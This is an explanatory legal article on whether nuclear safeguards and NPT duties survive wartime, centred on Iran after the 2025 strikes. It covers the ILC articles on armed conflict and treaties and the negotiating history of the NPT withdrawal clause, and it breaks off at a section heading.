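# Nuclear safeguards in wartime and withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after an attack

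## What the treaty and its safeguards agreements require, and what they say about war

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which governments began signing in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, measure a state's uranium and plutonium and compare the results with its records, so that the agency can tell other governments whether any of this material may have gone towards a weapon. War raises the legal questions of whether fighting suspends a state's duty to admit the inspectors and whether a state that has been attacked may leave the treaty.

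The current case is Iran, where in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. Seven of the damaged facilities contained declared nuclear material, according to the agency's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The attacks raised the question of whether Iran must still let inspectors into the wreckage and report what became of the uranium. Iran's government holds that normal inspection cannot go on under threat of further attack. On 19 November 2026, Western governments were still pressing it to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

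Two treaties bind a state in this position. The NPT, a treaty among states, bars members without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them (Article II) and obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards (Article III). The inspection rules are in a safeguards agreement, a separate treaty between one state and the IAEA. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974. The IAEA published the text as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), also known as INFCIRC/214. It closely follows a model, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA issued as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), so most of what holds for Iran also holds for other NPT members.

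A single refusal to admit inspectors can breach both the NPT and a state's safeguards agreement. But the NPT has no procedure for establishing that a member has violated it, as the US Congressional Research Service notes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors therefore handles disputes about inspections under the safeguards agreement.

### What a state owes the IAEA

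A safeguards agreement works much like an audit. The government keeps accounts of all nuclear material in peaceful use and divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones in which operators can measure whatever enters or leaves. Under Iran's agreement it must report each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. It must also send a report within 30 days of each physical stocktaking, which tests the books:

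book inventory = last physical inventory + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical inventory

Suppose a store begins with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. The books show 90 kg. If the stocktaking finds 89.5 kg, inspectors have to judge whether measurement error explains the missing half kilogram. After a bombing, the book balance can still be calculated, but it may be impossible to measure what is left and compare the two. The IAEA used Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records to estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025.

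The state must also give the IAEA design information describing each facility's layout and capacity and how material flows through it. It must report relevant changes early enough for the IAEA to adjust its procedures, and inspectors may visit to check that the facility matches the description.

During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the records. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, though some visits may be unannounced. Extra visits and access to other locations count as special inspections. The IAEA must consult the state before these inspections and needs its agreement to reach additional locations. If the two disagree, the matter can go to the Board or to arbitration.

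Safeguards are meant to detect, in good time, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA aims to detect its diversion within a month. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the agency needs to locate 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

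Article 68 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the provision that applies most directly to a bombed site, requires a special report "without delay" in either of two situations. The first is when an unusual incident leads the government to believe that it has, or may have, lost nuclear material above a set limit. The second is when the containment around the material has changed unexpectedly, so that someone could remove the material without authorisation. A government might try to avoid reporting under the first condition by maintaining that it believes nothing is missing. The second is harder to avoid because it depends on the state of the building, and a strike that breaks open a store or destroys its seals would seem to meet it. Article 73 then allows the IAEA to make a special inspection to verify the report.

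### What the text contains on war

Iran's agreement has 98 articles, and none mentions war, hostilities or force majeure, the usual legal term for an outside event that makes performance impossible. Article 14 uses the word "military" but does not deal with attacks on a state. It allows a state that has made an arrangement with the IAEA to take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives. The standard example is submarine reactors.

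The closest provision to a war clause is Article 76(d). If the state concludes that "unusual circumstances require extended limitations on access", it and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that still allow the agency to do its job, and the agency's Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. The clause would fit a bombed enrichment plant fairly well. Rauf lists unexploded ordnance and dispersed uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive compound that enrichment plants process, among the hazards inspectors would face. The state decides whether circumstances are unusual, but the clause covers only access, so the reporting duties continue. It also requires the state to make arrangements with the IAEA even though the state might prefer to refuse access.

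Being buried under rubble does not by itself end safeguards on uranium. Article 11 ends safeguards on material that the IAEA determines has become "practically irrecoverable". If the government thinks recovery from residues is impracticable for the time being, Article 35 requires it and the IAEA to consult on suitable measures.

Iran and the IAEA draw opposite conclusions from the missing war clause. Iran told the agency in September 2025 that its agreement has no provisions for safeguards "under war conditions", and that the two sides therefore had to negotiate a way to continue. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had already written to Iran on 15 August 2025 that implementation "cannot be suspended under any circumstances", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The text alone supports the IAEA's position better, because no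 clause gives the state a right to stop implementation on its own decision, and Article 76(d) already provides for abnormal conditions. But the agreement contains no equivalent of Grossi's phrase "under any circumstances", and general international law may supply a rule on war where a treaty has none.

### Suspension, withdrawal, termination and breach

Under paragraph 26 of the IAEA's model, a safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and Iran's version "shall remain in force as long as Iran is party to the Treaty". There is no separate way to withdraw from the agreement, so a government that wants to end inspections by lawful withdrawal has to leave the NPT itself under Article X, which requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. The state remains a party until the notice expires, so the safeguards agreement applies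 until then. Iran's public position is consistent with this. Its foreign ministry spokesman said in November 2026 that Iran would honour its NPT obligations for as long as it remained a member, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

Public debate often runs together four different things that can happen to a treaty. Suspension is a pause in the duty to perform a treaty that otherwise stays in force. Iran's agreement contains an example: under Article 23, IAEA safeguards under Iran's other agreements with the agency are suspended for as long as the NPT agreement is in force. Withdrawal is the exit of one state from a treaty that continues for the rest, as when North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. (Whether that exit was valid is another matter.)

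Termination ends the treaty itself. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an arrangement in Cairo on how to restart inspections. Ten weeks later Iran wrote that the arrangement should "henceforth be regarded as terminated". If Iran was right, the arrangement no longer bound anyone, since it had only two parties. The letter did not end the underlying safeguards agreement, which was a separate instrument.

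The remaining possibility is breach, in which the treaty stays in force and a party fails to do what it requires. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IAEA's Director General reported in 2003 that Iran, while its safeguards agreement was in force, had imported natural uranium and processed some of it without declaring either activity.

A valid suspension excuses a state from performing its obligations, but a state that calls its conduct a suspension may still be in breach. Iran enacted a law "suspending" cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. The Board stressed in its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that the agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended". Iran has continued to describe the suspension as temporary. In November 2026 it promised to resume full implementation once legal and practical conditions allowed,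 according to the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

Inspections can also stop without anyone claiming a legal suspension. When the bombing began on 13 June 2025, the IAEA halted its fieldwork for safety reasons, and Iran agreed. Grossi, quoted by Rauf, later called this an "inevitable suspension of the inspection work". In the agency's view, the safeguards obligations still applied while the work was stopped. This distinction is reasonable, though slightly in tension with Article 2, which gives the IAEA an obligation as well as a right to apply safeguards.

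### How the Board finds non-compliance

Non-compliance is the Board's formal finding that a state has breached its safeguards agreement. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report a problem to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

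There is no agreed test for non-compliance. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that the term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements, and that governments have left it undefined, presumably to keep room for unusual cases. The agency's staff make the technical assessment and member governments then vote, so the last step is political. Alvira also warns against treating a finding of non-compliance as proof of a secret weapons programme.

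An earlier Iranian case shows that a breach of safeguards obligations is not always treated as non-compliance. In 2007 Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to supply design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. It went back to an older rule that required the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's legal adviser said in 2009 that withholding the information was "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations, but that it was difficult to call this non-compliance in itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Board never made a finding on it.

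For a state at war, Article 19 of Iran's agreement may matter more. It allows the Board to report to the Security Council if the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no material has been diverted. This requires no proof that the state diverted anything or is at fault for the failure, so a bombing that puts uranium out of inspectors' reach could in principle be enough. But the Board must consider the assurance it already has and give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide more. Article 18 also lets the Board demand "essential and urgent" action at once, even while a dispute over the agreement is pending.

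The IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, so the finding could not have concerned wartime conduct. It rested on Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes, but the Board's resolution of that month recalls the 2025 finding and makes no new one. The resolution does treat the missing access as part of Iran's failure to remedy the earlier breach, and it repeats that the IAEA cannot verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material. It nearly amounts to a ruling that Iran's safeguards duties continued after the attack.

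The Board can take a long time to report to the Security Council. It first found against Iran in September 2005 and reported the finding in February 2006. After its second finding, it did not report until September 2026. In a joint statement that the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany called the report a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute, but also described how the Board had put it off at meeting after meeting.

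Unlike the IAEA, the Security Council can identify a threat to peace under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and impose demands or sanctions that UN members must carry out. It does not judge whether a state has violated the NPT. Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over those under any other treaty. A Council order to admit inspectors would therefore bind a state even after it had left the NPT. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran. The first required Iran to halt uranium enrichment, and four of the later ones imposed sanctions. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Russia and China voted against the IAEA Board's decision to report Iran in September 2026, and the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely.

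## The International Law Commission's articles on war and treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the main code on how states make, interpret and end treaties, has no rule on war. Its Article 73 leaves open questions arising from "the outbreak of hostilities between States". The fullest modern attempt to fill this gap is a set of 18 articles adopted in 2011 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 lawyers who codify and develop international law.

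The Commission had drafted the 1969 convention and had deliberately left war out. Brownlie (2005) reviews its reasons in *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*. In 1963 the members thought that the subject would draw them into the UN Charter's rules on force, and so into arguments over whether particular wars were lawful. In 1966 they added that war had become "an entirely abnormal condition", whose consequences did not belong among the rules for normal relations between states. They wanted the convention not to mention the subject, but governments inserted the express reservation at the Vienna conference.

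A state at war can still rely on the convention's ordinary grounds for suspending or ending a treaty, as Zrilič (2022) points out in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, so the gap is narrower than it may look. One ground is impossibility of performance, which requires the loss of an object that the treaty cannot work without. Another is a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The change must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform what they still have to do. Courts have rarely accepted this argument. The convention leaves open whether war itself affects a treaty when neither ground is available.

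### How courts abandoned the idea that war ends treaties

Well into the nineteenth century, the usual view was that war ended every treaty between the enemies. In *The Louis* (1817), a case about a French slave ship, the British High Court of Admiralty called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations "are dissipated by the first hostility". The US Supreme Court was more careful in *Society for the Propagation of the Gospel v. Town of New Haven* (1823). It had to decide whether treaty protection for British landowners still covered an English missionary society's land in Vermont after the War of 1812. The court held that treaties meant to be permanent, and to cover war as well as peace, do not end when war begins and are "at most, suspended while it lasts".

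*Karnuth v. United States* (1929) concerned the 1794 Jay Treaty between Britain and the United States. Article III let each country's subjects cross freely into the other's territory. The Supreme Court held that the War of 1812 had ended that right, but did not hold that it had ended the whole treaty. In the court's view, boundary settlements and rights to keep and pass on land generally survive a war, while treaties of alliance and friendship are "absolutely annulled". It also admitted that the law was "still in the making".

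By then judges were asking whether a particular provision could operate during a war. Benjamin Cardozo, as a New York judge, had asked in *Techt v. Hughes* (1920) whether the provision was "inconsistent with the policy or safety of the nation in the emergency of war". The Supreme Court applied a similar test in *Clark v. Allen* (1947) and held that Germans could still inherit land in the United States under a 1923 treaty.

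These cases are a weak guide to a nuclear treaty because most of them involve land, leases or inheritance under agreements between two countries. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) also treat national courts as a problematic source, because judges may follow their own government's lead.

The commentaries reproduce two official letters of January 1948 on how war affects multilateral treaties. The British Foreign Office wrote that war suspended these treaties between enemies and that they revived automatically with peace. It thought they were especially unlikely to lapse if neutral states were also parties. Three weeks later the US State Department's legal adviser took much the same view and added that such treaties stayed in force between a state at war and a neutral one. Both letters dealt only with technical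 or "non-political" treaties, a description that hardly fits a treaty on nuclear weapons. But they distinguish a state's treaty relations with its enemy from its relations with the other parties, which matters for the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it has some 190 members.

In 1985 the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, resolved that the outbreak of an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend treaties between the states fighting. The resolution also included provisions on self-defence and aggression, which the Commission later adapted.

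The Commission took up the subject in 2004 and gave it to Ian Brownlie, a British international lawyer. Brownlie found four theories in the literature. The first was that war was the opposite of peace and ended all treaties. The second was that treaties survived if they were compatible with the hostilities, and the third was that their survival depended on what the parties had intended. The fourth, more recent theory was that force should not dissolve treaties, because the UN Charter restricts its use. Brownlie called the thinking "relatively unsophisticated and incoherent". He put forward a complete draft at once, hoping that governments would respond with evidence of their own practice.

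The Commission finished a first version of the articles in 2008, according to its official chronology of the project, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*. Lucius Caflisch, a Swiss lawyer, succeeded Brownlie in 2009 and revised the draft in light of government comments. The Commission adopted the final text in May 2011.

### The test in Articles 3 to 7

Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not *ipso facto* end or suspend a treaty. This rule applies between enemies and also between a state at war and a state at peace, a relationship that the Institute's resolution had not covered.

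The Commission chose the negative wording deliberately. One government wanted it to write that treaties survive unless an exception applies. Caflisch answered that such a statement "was not in keeping with reality", according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3051st meeting* (2010). Under a presumption of survival, a state that wanted to suspend a treaty would have to show why its case was exceptional. Under Article 3, that state cannot rely on the war alone, but its opponents also need more than Article 3 to show that the treaty still applies. Zrilič describes the articles as containing a presumption that most treaties survive. Caflisch, in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, denies that Article 3 amounts to "an outright presumption of continuity", and the commentary supports him.

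The Commission left withdrawal out of Article 3 because withdrawal requires a conscious decision by a government, whereas Article 3 concerns legal effects that occur automatically. On this approach, war by itself never takes a state out of a treaty.

The next step is to read the treaty. Under Article 4, any provision it has on armed conflict applies. One example is the rule on wartime withdrawal in the 1997 landmine ban. If the treaty has no such provision or is unclear, Article 5 requires the ordinary rules of interpretation, chiefly those in the 1969 convention, which are based on the meaning of the words in their context and the treaty's object and purpose. The Commission declined to mention the parties' intention, partly because treaty drafters seldom indicate what they want to happen in wartime.

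If interpretation gives no conclusive answer, Article 6 requires considering all relevant factors, including the nature of the treaty (its subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties) and the character of the conflict (its territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration). The commentary warns against assuming that a war affects a state's treaty relations with third states in the same way as those with its enemy.

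Article 7 refers to an annex listing twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue in wartime, at least in part. They include treaties on the law of war, boundaries, human rights and diplomatic relations, and the founding treaties of international organisations. Listed treaties are presumed to continue, but a state can rebut that presumption. Because the list is only indicative, a treaty's absence from it does not settle whether the treaty continues.

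The evidence behind the annex is uneven. The Commission relied heavily on US practice and on generations of writers, and admitted that governments were unlikely to supply much more evidence. It also had the UN Secretariat's *The effect of armed conflict on treaties* (2005), a 95-page survey of practice and scholarship. According to Zrilič, the survey found that the record on treaties of friendship and commerce was varied and controversial, yet the Commission included them in the annex. The annex is therefore partly a statement of what the Commission thought desirable.

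### What the test means for the NPT

Arms control is not among the twelve categories, nor was it among the eleven in Brownlie's 2005 draft. Iran and Austria did not raise it in their written comments of 2010. Iran was mainly concerned with boundary treaties and the powers of the Security Council, and Austria took its main example from investment treaties. One therefore has to apply the whole sequence to the NPT.

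The first step under Article 3 is to identify the treaty relations the war could affect. Israel has never joined the NPT, so the treaty creates no relations between Iran and Israel. The United States is a party, as are some 190 other states, and most of the others took no part in the attacks on Iran. The fighting alone does not suspend Iran's duties towards any of these parties. Article 4 does not apply, because the NPT has no article on its operation during armed conflict.

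Interpreting the NPT under Article 5 favours the view that it stays in force during war. Its preamble gives the danger of nuclear war as a reason for the treaty. A ban on acquiring nuclear weapons would also achieve little if it lapsed when fighting began, because that is when a government has most reason to want them. Article X of the NPT already provides for security emergencies by allowing states to withdraw, which suggests that the drafters expected a threatened state to leave openly or keep its promises, rather than suspend them while remaining a member.

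The drafting history shows, however, that the United States, a principal drafter of the NPT, did not expect every provision to hold in every war. When the US government sent the treaty to the Senate in 1968, it included answers it had given to allies' questions about the draft. In one of them it took the position that after a decision to go to war "the treaty would no longer be controlling". That answer concerned NATO plans under which allies might receive American warheads in a war, not inspections, and one government's assurance to its allies cannot fix the meaning of a treaty for all its members.

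If doubt remains, the NPT's large membership weighs in favour of its survival under Article 6. The commentary recommends limiting a war's effect on treaties with many parties outside the conflict. Austria went further in its comments, published in the International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2010). It distinguished multilateral treaties that work as exchanges between pairs of states from those under which each state owes its duties to all the others together. In an exchange, a state can stop performing its duties towards an enemy and continue performing them towards everyone else. The NPT's central promise cannot be divided this way, because a state that builds a bomb breaks its promise to every other party. Austria asked the Commission to address this difference, but Article 6 as adopted mentions only the number of parties.

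The character of the conflict is the factor that most supports suspension. Strikes on nuclear sites interfere directly with inspection, and a long war could do so for years. But this interference is mainly a reason to limit inspectors' access to damaged or dangerous places. It is a much weaker reason to suspend reports on undamaged plants, and almost no reason to suspend the ban on weapons.

The annex category most likely to cover the NPT is "multilateral law-making treaties". The commentary takes its definition from the British jurist Arnold McNair, who described these as treaties that make rules for the parties' future conduct "without creating an international regime, status, or system". The NPT certainly makes such rules. McNair's examples include the Pact of Paris of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy, so a treaty can belong to the category even if it concerns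 national security.

There are good arguments against classing the NPT as a law-making treaty. It sets up an inspection system and divides its members into states with and without nuclear weapons, which looks like the kind of regime that McNair's definition excludes. McNair also inferred a treaty's survival in war from an intention to make permanent law, but the NPT allows withdrawal and had an initial term of 25 years, which its members made indefinite only in 1995. A neighbouring category covers treaties that create a "permanent regime or status", but the examples are mostly territorial, such as boundaries and the neutralisation of Switzerland. The Commission also found the term "law-making" "somewhat problematic". The annex therefore offers only modest support for the NPT's survival, and the case depends mainly on Articles 3, 5 and 6.

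### Notice, self-defence and aggression

Under Article 9, a state that believes the test allows it to suspend or leave a treaty must first notify the other parties, or the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The notice takes effect when the other parties receive it. They may object within a reasonable time, for which the Commission set no figure, and the states must then seek a peaceful settlement. Until they reach one, the state's right to suspend or leave remains unresolved. Under the NPT, any other member could object.

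Under Article 11, a suspension normally covers the whole treaty. A state may suspend some clauses alone only if they can operate separately from the rest, if the other parties' consent to the treaty did not essentially depend on them, and if it would not be unjust to keep the rest in force. A state probably could not suspend inspections under Article III of the NPT while keeping the benefit of Article IV, which protects its access to peaceful nuclear technology, because other members promised to share that technology on the understanding that inspectors would check its use.

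Under Article 12, a state loses the right to suspend or leave a treaty because of a war if it knows the facts and still agrees, expressly or through conduct that amounts to acquiescence, that the treaty remains in force. According to the commentary, states should wait until the consequences of a conflict are reasonably clear before committing themselves. Iran's foreign ministry promised in November 2026 to honour the NPT while Iran is a member, so Iran would find it hard to argue that the attacks of 2025 had suspended the treaty. Article 12 covers only rights that arise from the war, so Iran would keep its separate right to withdraw under Article X of the NPT.

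Article 14 is the most useful of the articles to an attacked state. It allows a state acting in lawful self-defence to suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, "insofar as that operation is incompatible with the exercise of that right". The Commission wanted to prevent an aggressor that has broken the UN Charter from insisting that its victim observe treaties that stop the victim from defending itself.

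Article 14 allows a state acting in self-defence to suspend a treaty but not to terminate it. The Commission had mainly treaties between the aggressor and the victim in mind, although it did not rule out suspending treaties with third states. According to the commentary, the article is also subject to Articles 6 and 7, so self-defence cannot justify a suspension that the general test would forbid. Austria had asked for this restriction to appear in the article itself, but the Commission put it only in the commentary.

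Incompatibility is the hardest condition to meet for a state that wants to stop inspections. Iran has invoked self-defence since the attacks, and under Article 14 it would have to show how an inspector's visit or a report on uranium stocks would interfere with its defence. The condition might be easier to meet for a visit to a particular site during a bombing campaign than for a written inventory months later. The articles define armed conflict between states as "resort to armed force". The Commission meant this to include occupations and blockades even when there is no fighting, but a threat of future attack does not obviously qualify.

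Article 15 restricts the attacker but gives the victim no right to leave a treaty. A state that commits aggression may not suspend, end or leave a treaty because of the resulting war if it would benefit from doing so. Under the commentary, the Security Council decides who the aggressor is, and until it does, the accused state may use the ordinary test. The United States can veto any such finding against itself. Even without the veto, the article would have little effect in the Iranian case, since Israel is outside the NPT and the United States has not tried to suspend the treaty.

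Article 16 preserves the effect of Security Council decisions, so a binding order to admit inspectors would override even a good case for suspension.

### Why safeguards agreements fall outside the articles

All these rules concern relations between states. Paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 1 excludes treaties between states and international organisations, including safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The Commission thought that covering these treaties would make the project too complicated for too little benefit, since organisations "rarely if ever engage in armed conflict" to an extent that affects their treaties. It recognised that a war could affect an organisation as a third party and that some of the articles "might apply by analogy", but left the subject for a possible future project.

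Caflisch told the Commission in 2010 that governments disagreed about excluding these treaties, and that new research would cause a long delay. The Commission had already asked selected organisations how war affected their treaties. Four had replied by February 2008, according to the Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2008). The IAEA wrote on 26 November 2007 that it had no comments, passing up a chance to put on record, long before the attacks on Iran, that a safeguards agreement continues in wartime.

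A second Vienna Convention, adopted in 1986, covers treaties to which international organisations are parties. Its Article 74, like Article 73 of the earlier convention, leaves open questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities between states. Therefore, neither the Vienna conventions nor the Commission's articles directly settle whether a war suspends a safeguards agreement.

Because of this exclusion, the IAEA cannot cite Article 3 as a rule that governs its agreement with Iran, and Iran cannot cite Article 14 as a rule that lets it suspend the agreement. Both have to argue from analogy or from customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them out of a sense of legal duty.

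The analogy seems reasonable for Article 3. If war does not automatically suspend a state's treaties with neutral states, it is hard to see why it should automatically suspend a treaty with an organisation that is not fighting either. In its 2008 reply, the European Commission described how the European Community suspended a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in November 1991 because of the war there. The outbreak of fighting had not suspended the agreement automatically, so the Community had to decide to suspend it.

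An importer challenged that suspension before the European Court of Justice, which upheld it in the *Racke* case (1998) on the ground of a fundamental change of circumstances. The court reasoned that peace in Yugoslavia was an essential condition for an agreement meant to promote trade and cooperation. It also held that a state could suspend a treaty on this ground even if the parties could still carry it out. This reasoning does not apply easily to safeguards, because governments created inspections when they did not fully trust one another, and an agreement to verify uranium stocks does not presuppose peace the way an agreement to expand trade does.

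Under Article III of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons also owe the other members a duty to accept safeguards. Even if Iran found a rule that allowed it to suspend its agreement with the IAEA, it would still have to explain to the other NPT members why it was not accepting safeguards. Because the NPT is a treaty between states, the Commission's test applies to that explanation, including the conditions for selective suspension in Article 11 of its articles.

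The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, is also a treaty between states, and the annex includes founding treaties of international organisations. The Statute is therefore presumed to continue in wartime, along with the Board's power to find non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The annex gives no similar support to detailed duties found only in the safeguards agreement, such as the deadlines for inventory reports. Whether those duties continue in wartime depends on the agreement's text and any relevant customary law.

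### Legal standing and the views of governments

The articles bind states only where they reflect customary law, because they are not a treaty. In December 2011 the UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, without deciding whether to turn them into a convention. It commended them again in 2014. In 2017 it invited states to use them as a reference and said it would return to the subject "at an appropriate time".

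Article 3 has the strongest support. Caflisch reported in 2010 that no government had objected to it outright, although some wanted different wording. Other provisions are more contested. Zrilič reports that in 2017 Russia, Sudan and Iran opposed applying the articles to civil wars, while the United States preferred the definition of armed conflict in the Geneva Conventions. Algeria, Sudan and Bangladesh were among the states that criticised the list of treaties in the annex.

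An arbitral tribunal applied the articles for the first time in *Guris v. Syria* (2020). Guris, a Turkish construction company, had invested in two cement plants in Syria, which it said armed groups had looted and seized during the civil war. When it claimed compensation under an investment treaty between Turkey and Syria, Syria argued that the war had suspended the treaty from April 2011. The tribunal disagreed, holding that Syria had never given notice of a suspension and that the treaty's provisions on protecting investments in wartime showed that it was meant to continue.

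Zrilič thinks the tribunal gave the articles too much authority. He argues that the duty to give notice was not established custom, and the court in *Racke* had already held that the detailed notice procedure in the 1969 convention was not custom either. He adds that the annex does not reflect custom and that the tribunal should have considered whether some clauses could survive without the rest. If he is right, the IAEA and Western governments can rely on the general principle in Article 3 with some confidence, but would have a weaker case if they argued that a suspension was void merely because Iran had failed to follow Article 9.

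Iran commented on the articles years before the attacks. In written comments of March 2010, it wanted Article 3 to state affirmatively that treaties continue. By 20 October 2017, it had changed its position on the wording. Its representative told the General Assembly's legal committee that Iran supported Article 3 and that the Commission had "rightly decided" against the affirmative form (Bagherpour Ardekani, 2017, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*). He wanted the articles to serve as guidance and saw no need for a convention.

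Iran also opposed considering the character of a conflict under Article 6. In 2010 it warned that doing so might imply that the more intense a war became, the more likely it was to suspend treaties between the enemies. The character of the conflict is the factor in the Commission's test that would now help Iran most. Iran's support for Article 3 is also hard to reconcile with its argument in September 2025 based on the lack of a war clause in its safeguards agreement. Under the test Iran endorsed, a treaty that does not mention war has to be interpreted, and the omission does not free the state from its duties.

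Iran's reliance on self-defence is more consistent with its earlier position. Bagherpour Ardekani called Article 14 a "welcome inclusion" and fully supported Article 15. He wanted the ban on benefiting from a war, which the Commission had limited to aggression, to cover any use of force that violates the Charter.

Bagherpour Ardekani's strongest objection was to Article 16, which he wanted the Commission to delete. The commentary treats Security Council decisions as taking priority over other treaties under Article 103 of the UN Charter, and describes this view as widely accepted. Iran maintains that Article 103 gives priority only to obligations in the Charter. In 2010 it also argued that members need to carry out only those Council decisions that accord with the Charter. Iran could use the same argument against a future Council order to readmit inspectors, although Article 25 of the Charter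 separately commits every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions.

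## The NPT's withdrawal clause

A state that wants to leave the NPT after an attack must use Article X(1), because war by itself does not take it out of the treaty. The clause gives each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", the right to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state must give three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, and the notice must identify those events.

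The treaty defines none of the main terms. The negotiators left them vague on purpose, for reasons that go back to an earlier treaty.

### From the test ban to the NPT

Most of the clause's wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests above ground. An Anglo-American draft of August 1962 would have let a party withdraw if another party broke the treaty, if a state outside it conducted tests that might endanger the party's security, or if explosions occurred that nobody could trace. The party could also have asked for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

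The Americans wanted a withdrawal clause because some senators feared that China would soon begin testing and might otherwise have opposed the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, disliked the list of grounds for withdrawal. Gromyko held that any state could abandon an obligation that had come to conflict with its supreme interests, and he did not want the text to hint at China. The compromise was the phrase about extraordinary events, which covered a Chinese test without mentioning one.

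When the two governments drafted the NPT, the Soviet side thought a withdrawal clause was unnecessary and feared it would imply that states had no right to leave a treaty unless the treaty granted it. The Americans insisted on a clause, again citing the Senate. The final text opens with the sovereign right to withdraw and then attaches conditions. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) describes this as a compromise between the two positions. The paper relies largely on the standard history of the negotiations, published by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker in 1980.

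Italy and West Germany worried that NATO might dissolve, and they resisted a permanent promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The withdrawal clause's loose wording let them assume that they could leave the treaty if NATO ended. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, named the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal.

The NPT's drafters required a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council and give its reasons, neither of which the test ban treaty required. Shaker called these additions a "brake on hasty withdrawal action" that left the basic right to withdraw intact.

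When a committee of eighteen nations debated the draft treaty in Geneva, several governments tried to make withdrawal easier. Brazil wanted the clause to cover circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a country's supreme interest. Burma wanted a failure to pursue disarmament in good faith to count as grounds for withdrawal. Nigeria proposed that a state could leave if the treaty was failing to achieve its aims, or if other states' refusal to join upset the balance of power in its region. Canada objected that this would delay ratification. Nigeria then suggested adding "important international developments" likely to harm a country's "national interests", a much weaker condition than harm to its supreme interests. Romania proposed deleting the requirement for a statement of reasons.

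In March 1966, Egypt objected to giving each state "absolute discretionary power" over its own exit. It wanted to allow withdrawal only after a breach of the treaty, or if a third state supplied nuclear weapons to another.

None of these proposals changed the text. Egypt made its statement some seventeen months before the joint American-Soviet draft appeared, and the limit it wanted is not in the treaty, though Bunn and Timerbaev cite the statement as a sign that delegations accepted the draft's wording as a real limit on withdrawal. Near the end of the negotiations, American officials warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" while still a party to the treaty, then leave and quickly acquire weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

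### The American reading for wartime

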